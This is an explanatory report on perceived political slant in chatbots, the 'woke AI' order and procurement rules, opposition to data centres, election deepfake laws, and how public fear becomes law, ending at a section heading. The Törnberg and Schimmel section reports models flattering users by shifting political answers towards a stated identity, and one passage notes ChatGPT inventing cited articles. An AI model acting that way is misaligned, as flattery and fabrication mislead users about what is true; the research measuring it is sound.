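In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. They showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, without naming the models, and asked about the answers' slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that across 180,126 judgements, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views.

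*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which was the smallest. Models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises them as unbiased, had the second-largest perceived slant to the left. Readers weren't told which company made each model, so Musk's reputation can't have influenced them.

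Readers saw less slant when models were told to answer neutrally. This was especially true of Republicans, who also became slightly more interested in using the models. On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while a Google model with the neutral instruction gave strong arguments for both sides. Readers trusted answers like Google's more and thought they were better.

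### Can an accurate answer look biased?

People tend to see bias against their own side even in balanced reporting, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports favoured the other side.

The hostile media effect can't account for the main finding. It predicts that Democrats would find the chatbots too conservative, but they saw a left-leaning slant. The effect may explain why Republicans saw a bigger slant than Democrats did in the same answers.

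Agreement between the parties that an answer leans left doesn't make it wrong, though. A Democrat can see the lean and still think the answer is true. Hall told Harrison that people might see bias even in a chatbot that simply states facts. This objection is weaker against this study, because most of its questions are about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. It is stronger for questions about vaccines or climate change, where an accurate summary of the evidence sounds left-leaning to many Americans. Training a chatbot to be truthful may also make it lean left. In a 2024 experiment, Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, only to prefer truthful statements, and the models tended to develop a modest left lean.

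A company that trained its chatbot to please these readers could also end up inventing a second side to every question. In a test by the *Washington Post*, Google's Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer territory for its resources, and that answer counted as balanced.

### Who does the model think is asking?

Most audits give the model a questionnaire written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three such questionnaires to six leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One was the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and another was a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. The third was a set of 1,540 Pew survey questions, with data on how Democrats and Republicans had answered them.

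For each survey question, they measured how far the model's answers were from each party's. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, and 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer yes, the model is 0.1 away from the Democrats and 0.6 away from the Republicans.

All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. On the survey questions, they were closer to Democrats 57–63% of the time, not far above an even split. This rose to 70–77% on the 500 questions that divided the parties most.

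The researchers then added one sentence before each question, in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell to between 14% and 43%, depending on the model. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85% and 93%. The rise was smaller than the fall, partly because the share was already high.

Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. That would explain the shift towards conservative answers, but the left lean also appeared when nobody had stated a political view. To find out why, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted. When the questioner gave no identity, the models picked the answer Democrats prefer in 75% of cases and the answer Republicans prefer in 11%. When asked who the questioner probably was, the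 models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. So the questionnaires may partly measure how models answer people they assume are researchers or pollsters.

The evidence for that last step is indirect because, as the researchers acknowledge, models' reports about themselves often don't match how they produce their answers. The experiment also doesn't show that the models are unbiased. Many people ask a chatbot about politics without saying who they are, and the questionnaire results suggest that they will get left-leaning answers. A conservative who has mentioned their politics may get conservative answers instead. That would be flattery, which a questionnaire won't detect if it doesn't say who is asking.

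### How much the instructions matter

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a *Washington Post* test that used the questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study. A reporter read each answer and noted whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists this figure for other models, including 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok and 7% for Gemini. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers.

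The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, which left little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a LessWrong post, repeated the test and removed the constraints one at a time. The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
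| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| None of the *Post*'s instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe if fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule removed questions such as the one about conquering territory.

A left lean remained when the post's author had the same answers rescored for their overall message. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 67% were at least somewhat left of centre, though only 11% were solidly left. Of Claude's, 16% were left of centre, all of them mildly. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose chatbots were being tested, did most of the scoring, although the author checked samples by hand and another company's model reviewed some of the disputes.

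The rerun also raises a doubt about the readers' ratings. One of the *Post*'s instructions was not to give "the essay" a title. Removing that instruction seemed to make answers more balanced, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, but the difference was within the margin of error. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same instructions with a longer word limit, so their readers may have rated answers that were more one-sided than those in a normal conversation.

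AI companies also run their own tests for bias. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that by OpenAI's own measure GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, and an AI grader judges whether the model helped both sides in each pair equally well. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, two Claude models scored 94% and 95%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

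A chatbot can score high on Anthropic's test and still lean left. It might write equally good speeches for and against rent control, yet take a side when a user asks for its opinion. The scores also depend on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when Claude was the grader, it failed some pairs because one side's answer had better evidence or a clearer structure, and the other grader seemed to give this less weight.

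### What an accusation of bias does

Most people haven't read any of these studies, but they may have heard that chatbots are biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested how hearing this affects people. Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, they recruited Americans from an online panel, with quotas for age, sex and party, and analysed the answers of 2,144 of them.

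Every participant believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. They rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 4 before and after discussing it with ChatGPT, which replied three times. The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade people of the economists' view as effectively as it could without making up evidence.

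Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first saw no message. The second read a general warning that AI systems may have biases. The third read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the opposing party, so Republicans read that it leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right. The fourth read the third group's warning with details of donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from the opposing party, either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

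| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the claim | Loss of persuasive effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| AI may have biases in general | No detectable difference from none | – |
| ChatGPT leans towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9–35%) |
| The same, with Altman's donations and photograph | 0.86 | 28% (16–40%) |

The loss is 1 − 0.86/1.20, or 28%. Among people who saw no message, 34.4% went beyond softening their view and either stopped agreeing with the claim or switched to the economists' position, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning.

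ChatGPT had the same instructions in all four groups, but Republicans and Democrats received contradictory warnings about it. It became less persuasive to both, so a warning didn't need to be true to work. The effect was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be chance. The study didn't vary the slant of the answers, so it can't show whether a warning does more when the chatbot really is biased. Since the general warning had no detectable effect, people seem to have cared more about which side the bias favoured than about the bias itself.

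People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, although the researchers had expected that people might stop paying attention to a chatbot they distrusted. Those who saw it were also less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, and slightly less inclined to trust chatbots in general.

If the economists are right, these people missed an accurate correction. But ChatGPT had been instructed to change their minds, so some suspicion was reasonable, and the same warning would have protected them against a chatbot with a dishonest aim. The study measured opinions only once, straight after a single conversation, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. Even after the strongest warning, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its influence.

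### From "woke AI" to a contract clause

President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" on 23 July 2025. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) supports the order with three incidents and no measurements. One AI model had changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, including the Pope and the Vikings. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for other races. A third had asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

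As with the Apple Card, a few striking cases prompted official action. The first incident was certainly real, and Google had suspended Gemini's generation of images of people because of it in February 2024. But two of the three incidents concerned images, while the order applies to large language models, which it defines by the text they produce. By July 2025, studies including Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's had measured how text models answer political questions, and those measurements would have been better evidence.

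The order requires federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral. Neutrality here means that developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. None of the studies above can show whether a bias was intentional. A model that leans left because of its training data might fail every test of bias and still comply.

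On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued instructions that let agencies ask AI vendors for the results of bias tests if they want more assurance, but don't require them to ask. The instructions, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, do require agencies to request the vendor's rules on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works, and guides for users. The vendor must also give users a way to send complaints. Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstated the requirement by describing the instructions as directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias.

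Agencies also had to set up a process by March 2026 for their staff to report answers that break the principles. This gives perceived bias an official role, since a civil servant who sees ideology in an answer can file a report without testing anything. If the agency agrees and the vendor refuses to fix the problem, the vendor can lose the contract. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticised the instructions for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

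The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause, and suppliers objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade coalition's complaint that contractors who resell or run other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

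The final version of the GSA's AI acquisition policy took effect on 19 October 2026. As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend its use at any time.

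Critics say the clause doesn't define "ideological content" clearly enough. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law whose "Hallelujah" is quoted in the title, thought the deletions showed how unworkable the original requirement had been.

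The Pentagon has kept the original wording. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the department reminded its buyers in a memo of 20 October that they must comply with the White House directives, and gave them model contract language for the two principles. Officials can adapt this language to the risk of each purchase.

Politicians have also used the word "woke" for things other than a chatbot's answers, and testing those answers for political bias cannot settle such accusations. According to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), Trump called Anthropic a woke company of the radical left after it refused to let the Pentagon use its systems without restriction.

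### When is perceived slant evidence of bias?

Readers' ratings are good evidence of bias if the readers don't know which model they are judging, if both parties see the same lean, and if the question turns on values. The answers should also resemble what users normally get. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study meets the first three conditions fairly well but the last only in part. For OpenAI the conclusion doesn't depend on that study alone, because a lean also appeared in the *Post*'s test and, in a milder form, in the rerun without the *Post*'s instructions. A moderate left lean in its models up to GPT-5.5 is therefore well supported. The case against Claude is weaker, and the one against Gemini weaker still. (The studies tested different generations of models, so some of these differences may reflect when each test took place.)

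Perceived slant does harm of its own when people reject sound answers because of what they have heard about the chatbot. A company can't fix this by retraining the model, since the warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment worked without any change to the model. Overcorrecting could make the distrust worse. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* warns that pressure to make chatbots lean conservative to please officials would also undermine trust. Democrats would then have more reason to distrust chatbots than they do now.

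Sometimes perceived slant is neither evidence of bias nor a harm. A reader may notice that an accurate answer about tariffs suits one party and still believe it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a speech against the death penalty will get the one-sided text they wanted. The 2025 order exempts judgements that the user has prompted, but an official who saw the speech without the request could easily report it as ideological.

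## When does public fear become law?

The order on "woke AI" needed only three incidents and a president's signature, whereas most laws need a majority of legislators, which most public worries about AI have never won. When a law does pass, it is often hard to tell whether public belief or actual harm led to it, because the two tend to grow together.

Timing can help show whether public belief or actual harm led to a law. If the law follows a jump in worry while measured harm stays level, or passes before any harm has happened, belief probably contributed more. It also matters how much voters care, since politicians can safely ignore a worry that doesn't affect anyone's vote. Legislators' stated reasons are weaker evidence, because legislators prefer reasons that will stand up in court. Comparisons between places are the most useful. If people in two states are equally worried and only one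 state passes a law, worry alone can't explain the law.

### Opposition to data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, are the best American case, because opinion, construction and law all changed within about a year. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports the sharpest shift. In June and July 2026, 61% of 1,320 adults opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%. Heavy users of AI were less pessimistic about the technology than other people but just as opposed to a data centre nearby.

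The level of opposition depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed in March, when Annenberg's figure was 49%. Gallup asked specifically about data centres for AI and had few undecided respondents, while Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which a quarter of its summer respondents chose. But opposition has risen in other polls that repeat their wording. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), the share opposed to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

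Gallup also asked about nuclear power stations, which laypeople ranked as the top hazard in Slovic's study. Only 53% opposed having one in their area, and opposition has never passed 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Clark and Halsey (2026) tested whether people object to data centres because they have no sense of scale. They surveyed 2,247 registered voters from an opt-in panel in December 2025. Everyone read that Microsoft's data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or one new aluminium smelter. Over 60% opposed a local data centre, and the comparisons made little difference.

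The comparisons may have cancelled each other out, since 17 Olympic pools sounds like a lot and seven golf courses doesn't. Every group also saw the raw figures, so the experiment can't show what effect those figures had.

The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion for developers. Its pollsters told 1,010 voters that modern centres reuse the same cooling water for up to ten years, and 37% said this made them more supportive, while 6% said it made them less so. But the poll had no control group, and respondents reported their own change of mind just after a one-sided message. Clark and Halsey's randomised test is better evidence, although it tested a different message.

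Opposition to data centres may have more to do with views of the AI industry than with water or power. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People seemed to weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities, but to judge data centres by what they thought of the AI industry. This is hard to reconcile with Annenberg's finding that views of AI held steady while opposition rose. One explanation is that people already disliked the industry and only realised in 2026 that they could act locally. Water Alternatives' *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring* makes the related argument that disputes over water are often about wider changes a community wants to prevent. If so, more efficient cooling won't win many people over.

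### Bans, pauses and vetoes

The Virginia institute says opposition has stalled or blocked over $100 billion of projects. *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, a briefing by the law firm McGuireWoods, gives $64 billion, but that matches an estimate from early 2025 and may be out of date. Both figures include delays, and Clark and Halsey think waits for grid connections delay the largest companies more than angry residents do.

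Local governments have acted most. By August 2026 more than 100 had banned or restricted data centres, according to McGuireWoods. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that on 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and went against data centres in all but one. These places don't represent the country, because somebody there had cared enough to get a measure on the ballot.

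State legislatures have been slower. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 bills in state legislatures in 2026, of which 47 had passed by the end of July. Sixteen of those imposed new rules and nine cut existing tax incentives. About 11% of the bills offered incentives to build, down from 32% in the previous count.

New York went furthest. On 4 June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued her own order on 14 July, which the law firm Linklaters summarises as a one-year pause in state environmental permits for centres of 50 megawatts or more. At the start of December the legislature's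 stricter bill had still not reached her. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*, describes the campaign to get it signed. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it.

### Water, bills and fumes

The best-known false figure about data centres comes from *Empire of AI*, a 2025 bestseller by the journalist Karen Hao. The book said that a centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use over a thousand times as much water as the town's 88,000 residents. Masley challenged the number in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. Hao (2025) confirmed the error, which came from a Chilean government document that gave litres instead of cubic metres, and took full responsibility. Her corrected line says the centre could use more water than the town's residents. Masley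 estimates about 22% of the town's use, so the two still differ by a factor of more than four.

The error can't have influenced what happened in Cerrillos, because the book came out in 2025. An environmental court had partly reversed the centre's permit in February 2024, and Google said that September that it would redesign the project around air cooling.

Defenders of data centres prefer national totals. *The Truth About Data Centers* (Weese, 2026) puts data centres' share of American water use at about 0.02%. That is roughly right for cooling alone, but it leaves out the water used by the power stations that supply them, which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated at about 12 times as much in 2023. National totals also don't show local strain. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft used 11.5 million gallons in one month, about 6% of all the water used in its Iowa district.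 That is 300 times the national share. Water that evaporates in cooling also usually falls as rain somewhere else, as The Aula Fellowship's *Climate Claims in Data Center Politics* points out.

Data centers place a larger burden on electricity than on water. Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* cites a Pew estimate that they used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 4% of American consumption, and a projection that this will more than double by 2030. Their share of the country's electricity use is some 200 times their share of its water use. Yet when Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons, 18% mentioned water and 18% mentioned energy. Nationally, at least, people seem to worry too much about water compared with power.

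Whether data centres raise household bills depends on the grid. Weese correctly objects that a much-repeated figure, a 267% price rise, was the highest local increase in a Bloomberg analysis and referred to wholesale prices, which are only part of a household's bill. But the independent monitor of PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of a single year's charges for reserving power supply, and customers pay those charges. Berkeley Lab researchers found that states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more users shared the fixed cost of the network. These findings are compatible, because new demand can lower bills while a grid has capacity to spare and raise them once it runs short.

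The clearest case of air pollution is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its Colossus data centre without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35 turbines, and the county later permitted 15. Weese, who thinks most fears about data centres are exaggerated, calls Colossus one of the most egregious examples of unethical building. Noise is harder to judge because it depends on the equipment and the distance to the nearest house, and nobody has measured it systematically across the country.

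The opponents' best argument is local and doesn't depend on the national totals. Neighbours live with the noise, the fumes and the new power lines, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Officials have sometimes negotiated under non-disclosure agreements, which several of the bills Bernard tracked would restrict. A town may reasonably refuse for these reasons.

Defenders can answer that these are mostly problems of where and how companies build, so rules on siting, power and emissions would address them. Turner Lee and West make a version of this case in their Brookings Institution piece, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. A ban in one county may also send the project to another with less water or dirtier electricity. Given Memphis and the PJM charges, Caruso (2026) goes too far in *The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies* by claiming that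 the opposition has no basis in evidence.

### Did belief produce the moratoria?

New York had hardly any large data centres when it paused them (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). Although the law appears to have come before the harm, legislators were responding to a forecast with some numbers behind it. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, most of it in 2025. That is about a third of the highest demand New York has ever recorded, though many of those projects will never be built. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, found that other governments, from Alaska to Florida, were also restricting data centres before anyone had proposed one.

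Public opinion doesn't explain why New York was first. Clark and Halsey found similar opposition in New York, California, Texas and Florida, and Gallup found less opposition in the East (68%) than in the Midwest (76%) or the South (75%). Texas did halt new grid connections pending an audit, but most states where the public is equally hostile have imposed no pause, in Maine's case because of one person's veto.

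New York's legislature voted on 4 June, before Annenberg's second survey began on 16 June. Opposition may have led to the moratorium, but news of the moratorium may also have raised opposition.

The legislators' stated reasons were almost all about water, power, land and money. Bernard notes that many local activists dislike AI itself, but this dislike hardly appears in the state bills. It does appear in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium until AI safety and labour laws are passed.

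Public belief had its clearest effect through elections. Wilkins (2026), in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash*, describes a memo in which the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned AI companies that if Jon Husted, the senator for Ohio, lost and data centres were blamed, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one". Husted lost in November to Sherrod Brown, who had campaigned hard on data centres. It was a good year for Democrats, so data centres may not have decided the race, but politicians who believe they did will behave as the committee predicted.

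### Laws against election deepfakes

Laws against election deepfakes, by contrast, came quickly, in Republican and Democratic states alike, before anyone had shown much harm. Texas passed the first in 2019 and California followed about four months later. The most notorious political fake of that year, a video that made Nancy Pelosi seem drunk, was ordinary footage slowed down. Five states had such laws by the end of 2023, 20 by the end of 2024 and 28 by the end of 2025. Most require a label on AI-made campaign material, and some ban deceptive fakes for a set period before an election.

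The 2024 wave followed a call in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and told Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general estimated that it reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people. Biden won the primary easily, although his name wasn't on the ballot. Within 18 days the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing law on automated calls already covered AI voices, and it later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million. Kramer said he had wanted to show how dangerous AI was. In 2025 a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges.

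The call probably sped up some laws, but it can't have started them all, since Wisconsin's bill dated from the previous autumn. Legislators in early 2024 also couldn't have known how few fakes fact-checkers would find that year, so they acted on expectations, as New York did over data centres. They may also have found this fear unusually easy to act on, because they are the likely victims of a fake and the early labelling laws cost no large industry much.

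Judges have been less receptive. California passed stricter laws in September 2024, after Elon Musk shared a parody by Christopher Kohls that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. A federal judge blocked most of one law within weeks and struck it down in August 2025 for violating free speech. He also struck down a companion law that required platforms to remove fakes, because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge from Kohls and a state legislator, but the appeals court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The court held that the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for an emergency block. Minnesota's expert witness, a Stanford misinformation specialist, admitted that his statement on the dangers of deepfakes cited articles that ChatGPT had invented.

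Fakes in election campaigns might increase support for laws that restrict far more than fakes. In *Deceptive uses of Artificial Intelligence in elections strengthen support for AI ban* (2024), Andreas Jungherr, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Alexander Wuttke surveyed and ran experiments on 7,635 Americans. People disliked campaigns' deceptive uses of AI far more than ordinary uses such as drafting emails. Reading about the deceptive uses made them more likely to support stopping AI development, but hardly lowered their opinion of the party responsible. A party that uses fakes may therefore lose little, while people blame the technology. The study measured only questionnaire answers, which are weak evidence of how people would vote on a halt.

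### Worries that produced no law

Political scientists have long tried to measure how often policy follows opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy moved the same way in 43% of cases, moved the opposite way in 22%, and did not change in most of the rest. It followed opinion more often when the shift was large and the issue salient. Martin Gilens and Page (2014) were gloomier. Across 1,779 proposed policy changes, average citizens' preferences had almost no influence once the researchers took account of what rich people and organised interests wanted. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43% of the time. (Average and rich Americans usually want the same things, so ordinary people often get their way regardless.)

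The fears about AI fit this pattern of partial influence. The poll questions differ, so only large differences between the rows mean anything.

| Worry | Share of US adults | Law so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will use AI to spread election misinformation (2023) | 83% at least somewhat concerned | 28 states by the end of 2025 |
| AI might threaten human survival (September 2026) | 73% at least somewhat concerned | No ban |
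| Government has done too little to regulate AI (summer 2026) | 68% | No comprehensive federal law |
| A data centre nearby (summer 2026) | 61% opposed | Over 100 local limits and one statewide moratorium |

Successful laws each have a narrow target and an official with the power to act on it. A county board, for example, can refuse a building permit but has no power to block an AI model. The amount of public worry doesn't predict whether a law passes.

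Public consultation on AI hasn't worked well either. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied what three governments did after inviting public comments on AI. The United States received 326 comments, Australia 510 and Colombia 73. Colombia accepted comments for just over a week and published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, keeping the draft's structure and content. The United States mentioned the comments in its report but didn't show what difference they had made. Australia did the most, holding town halls and setting up a temporary expert group that commenters had asked for, but Aaronson and Moreno still judged none of the three "responsive".

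That verdict seems harsh on Australia, although the government has since dropped its plan for mandatory rules on high-risk AI. The comments are also a poor measure of public fear. The American consultation was about whether companies should release the inner workings of their models, and anonymous commenters strongly favoured openness. Officials who followed their advice would have loosened control over AI.

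The boldest attempt to turn fear into law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned. It would outlaw AI far more capable than humans and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine objected in November that it would criminalise some of today's systems. The bill has not passed and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Casar has said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

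Three months without a vote is weak evidence that Congress ignored the public, since only one or two bills in a hundred become law. How much voters care about AI probably matters more. So few Americans name it as the country's main problem that members of Congress have little reason to fear losing their seats over it.

### Can a false belief lead to a good law?

A law's effects don't depend on why legislators voted for it. Several of the new data-centre rules would be worth having even if fears about water were greatly exaggerated. Some make developers pay for the grid upgrades they need, or set money aside to clear the site if the project fails. A company that does no harm loses little by complying. A moratorium, by contrast, stops good projects along with bad ones. New York's lasts only a year, which limits the damage if the fears are wrong, provided that officials use the time to measure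 data centres' actual effects.

False beliefs do harm mainly by leading lawmakers to regulate the wrong thing. The Comics Code kept children from reading about werewolves but didn't make anyone safer. A state that believes water use is the main problem with data centres may push companies towards cooling systems that evaporate less water, but these usually need more electricity, which is the bigger burden on the national figures. People can also stop supporting a sound rule if they learn that the figure used to promote it was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

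Some laws that seem to rest on factual mistakes are based on values. A voter who rejects a data centre because she doesn't want her town to help build AI hasn't got any facts wrong, so correcting the figures for its water use won't address her objection.

With the superintelligence bill, nobody can yet show whether the belief behind it is true. Legislators have to compare the cost of the two possible errors. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, r the share of that risk the ban would remove, L the loss if catastrophe happened, and C the cost of giving up the benefits of advanced AI. On a simple expected-cost view, the ban is worth having if

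p × r × L > C

When the possible loss includes everyone's life, even a small probability of disaster can justify a bill with large costs. But the bill may reduce the risk only a little if other countries keep building AI, and its supporters and opponents disagree about how much it would help at least as much as they disagree about the probability of disaster. A poll on how worried people are can't settle either question.

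## What should safety communicators say when belief and measurement differ?

Legislators and voters who weigh a ban on superintelligence rely on others for information about the risk, including campaigners, company press officers, government scientists and researchers who publish test results. When an audience seems much more or much less worried than the evidence warrants, these communicators have to decide whether to correct the belief and how to word the correction. Researchers have tested some possible wordings, first in warnings about online falsehoods and more recently in warnings about AI.

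### Alarm, balance and reassurance

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, compared alarmist and balanced writing about disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread deliberately. In May 2022 they randomly assigned 1,790 Americans from an online panel to read an alarmist article, a balanced article or nothing. Neither article contained anything false, and both cited the same well-known studies of false news. The balanced one also cited research suggesting that false news reaches few people and has limited effects. The table shows how each article changed people's answers, on seven-point scales, compared with reading nothing.

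| Question | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| How big a problem is made-up news? | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Should government and platforms restrict falsehoods, even at the cost of free speech? | +0.19 | No detectable effect |
| Are you satisfied with American democracy? | −0.19 | No detectable effect |
| Should people accept election results even if the winners used false claims? | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

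The alarmist article had little room to raise worry, because people who read nothing already rated the problem at 5.6 out of 7. Its effects on democracy and free speech were about a tenth of a standard deviation and barely significant (p ≈ 0.04). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested seven outcomes. If the significance threshold were corrected for that (0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.007), none of the alarmist article's effects would have passed, while the balanced article's effect on worry would have passed easily. They expect the effects to build up with repeated warnings, but their experiment measured responses only once, after a single reading.

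The balanced article also leaned towards playing down false news. In a pilot test, about 50 readers per article rated how big a problem it made false news out to be, from 1 (no problem) to 7 (extremely big). The alarmist article averaged 6.72 and the balanced one 2.19, so most readers took the balanced one to mean that false news hardly mattered. It calmed people a good deal, yet their support for restricting speech didn't fall, so reassurance may not undo a policy preference that alarm has helped to create.

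Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, in *Too Much Alarmism?*, report preliminary results from an experiment with 2,300 people in Austria and 2,300 in the Czech Republic. One text presented misinformation as an imminent threat to democracy, another acknowledged the threat but stressed what individuals could do about it, and a third played the threat down. Compared with the other two, the alarmist text made people feel that democracy was in more danger and increased polarisation. People who read about what individuals could do became more willing to speak up against falsehoods. No text changed satisfaction with democracy.

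That last result conflicts with the small drop Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found, and with the American experiment in which even a reassuring infographic seemed to lower satisfaction. Communicators therefore have little reason to choose a wording for its effect on satisfaction with democracy. Polarisation and support for censorship are better reasons to avoid alarming people, although the evidence on both is preliminary or weak. The word "balanced" also covered two different texts, one with added evidence that the threat was limited and another with added information about something readers could do.

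### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

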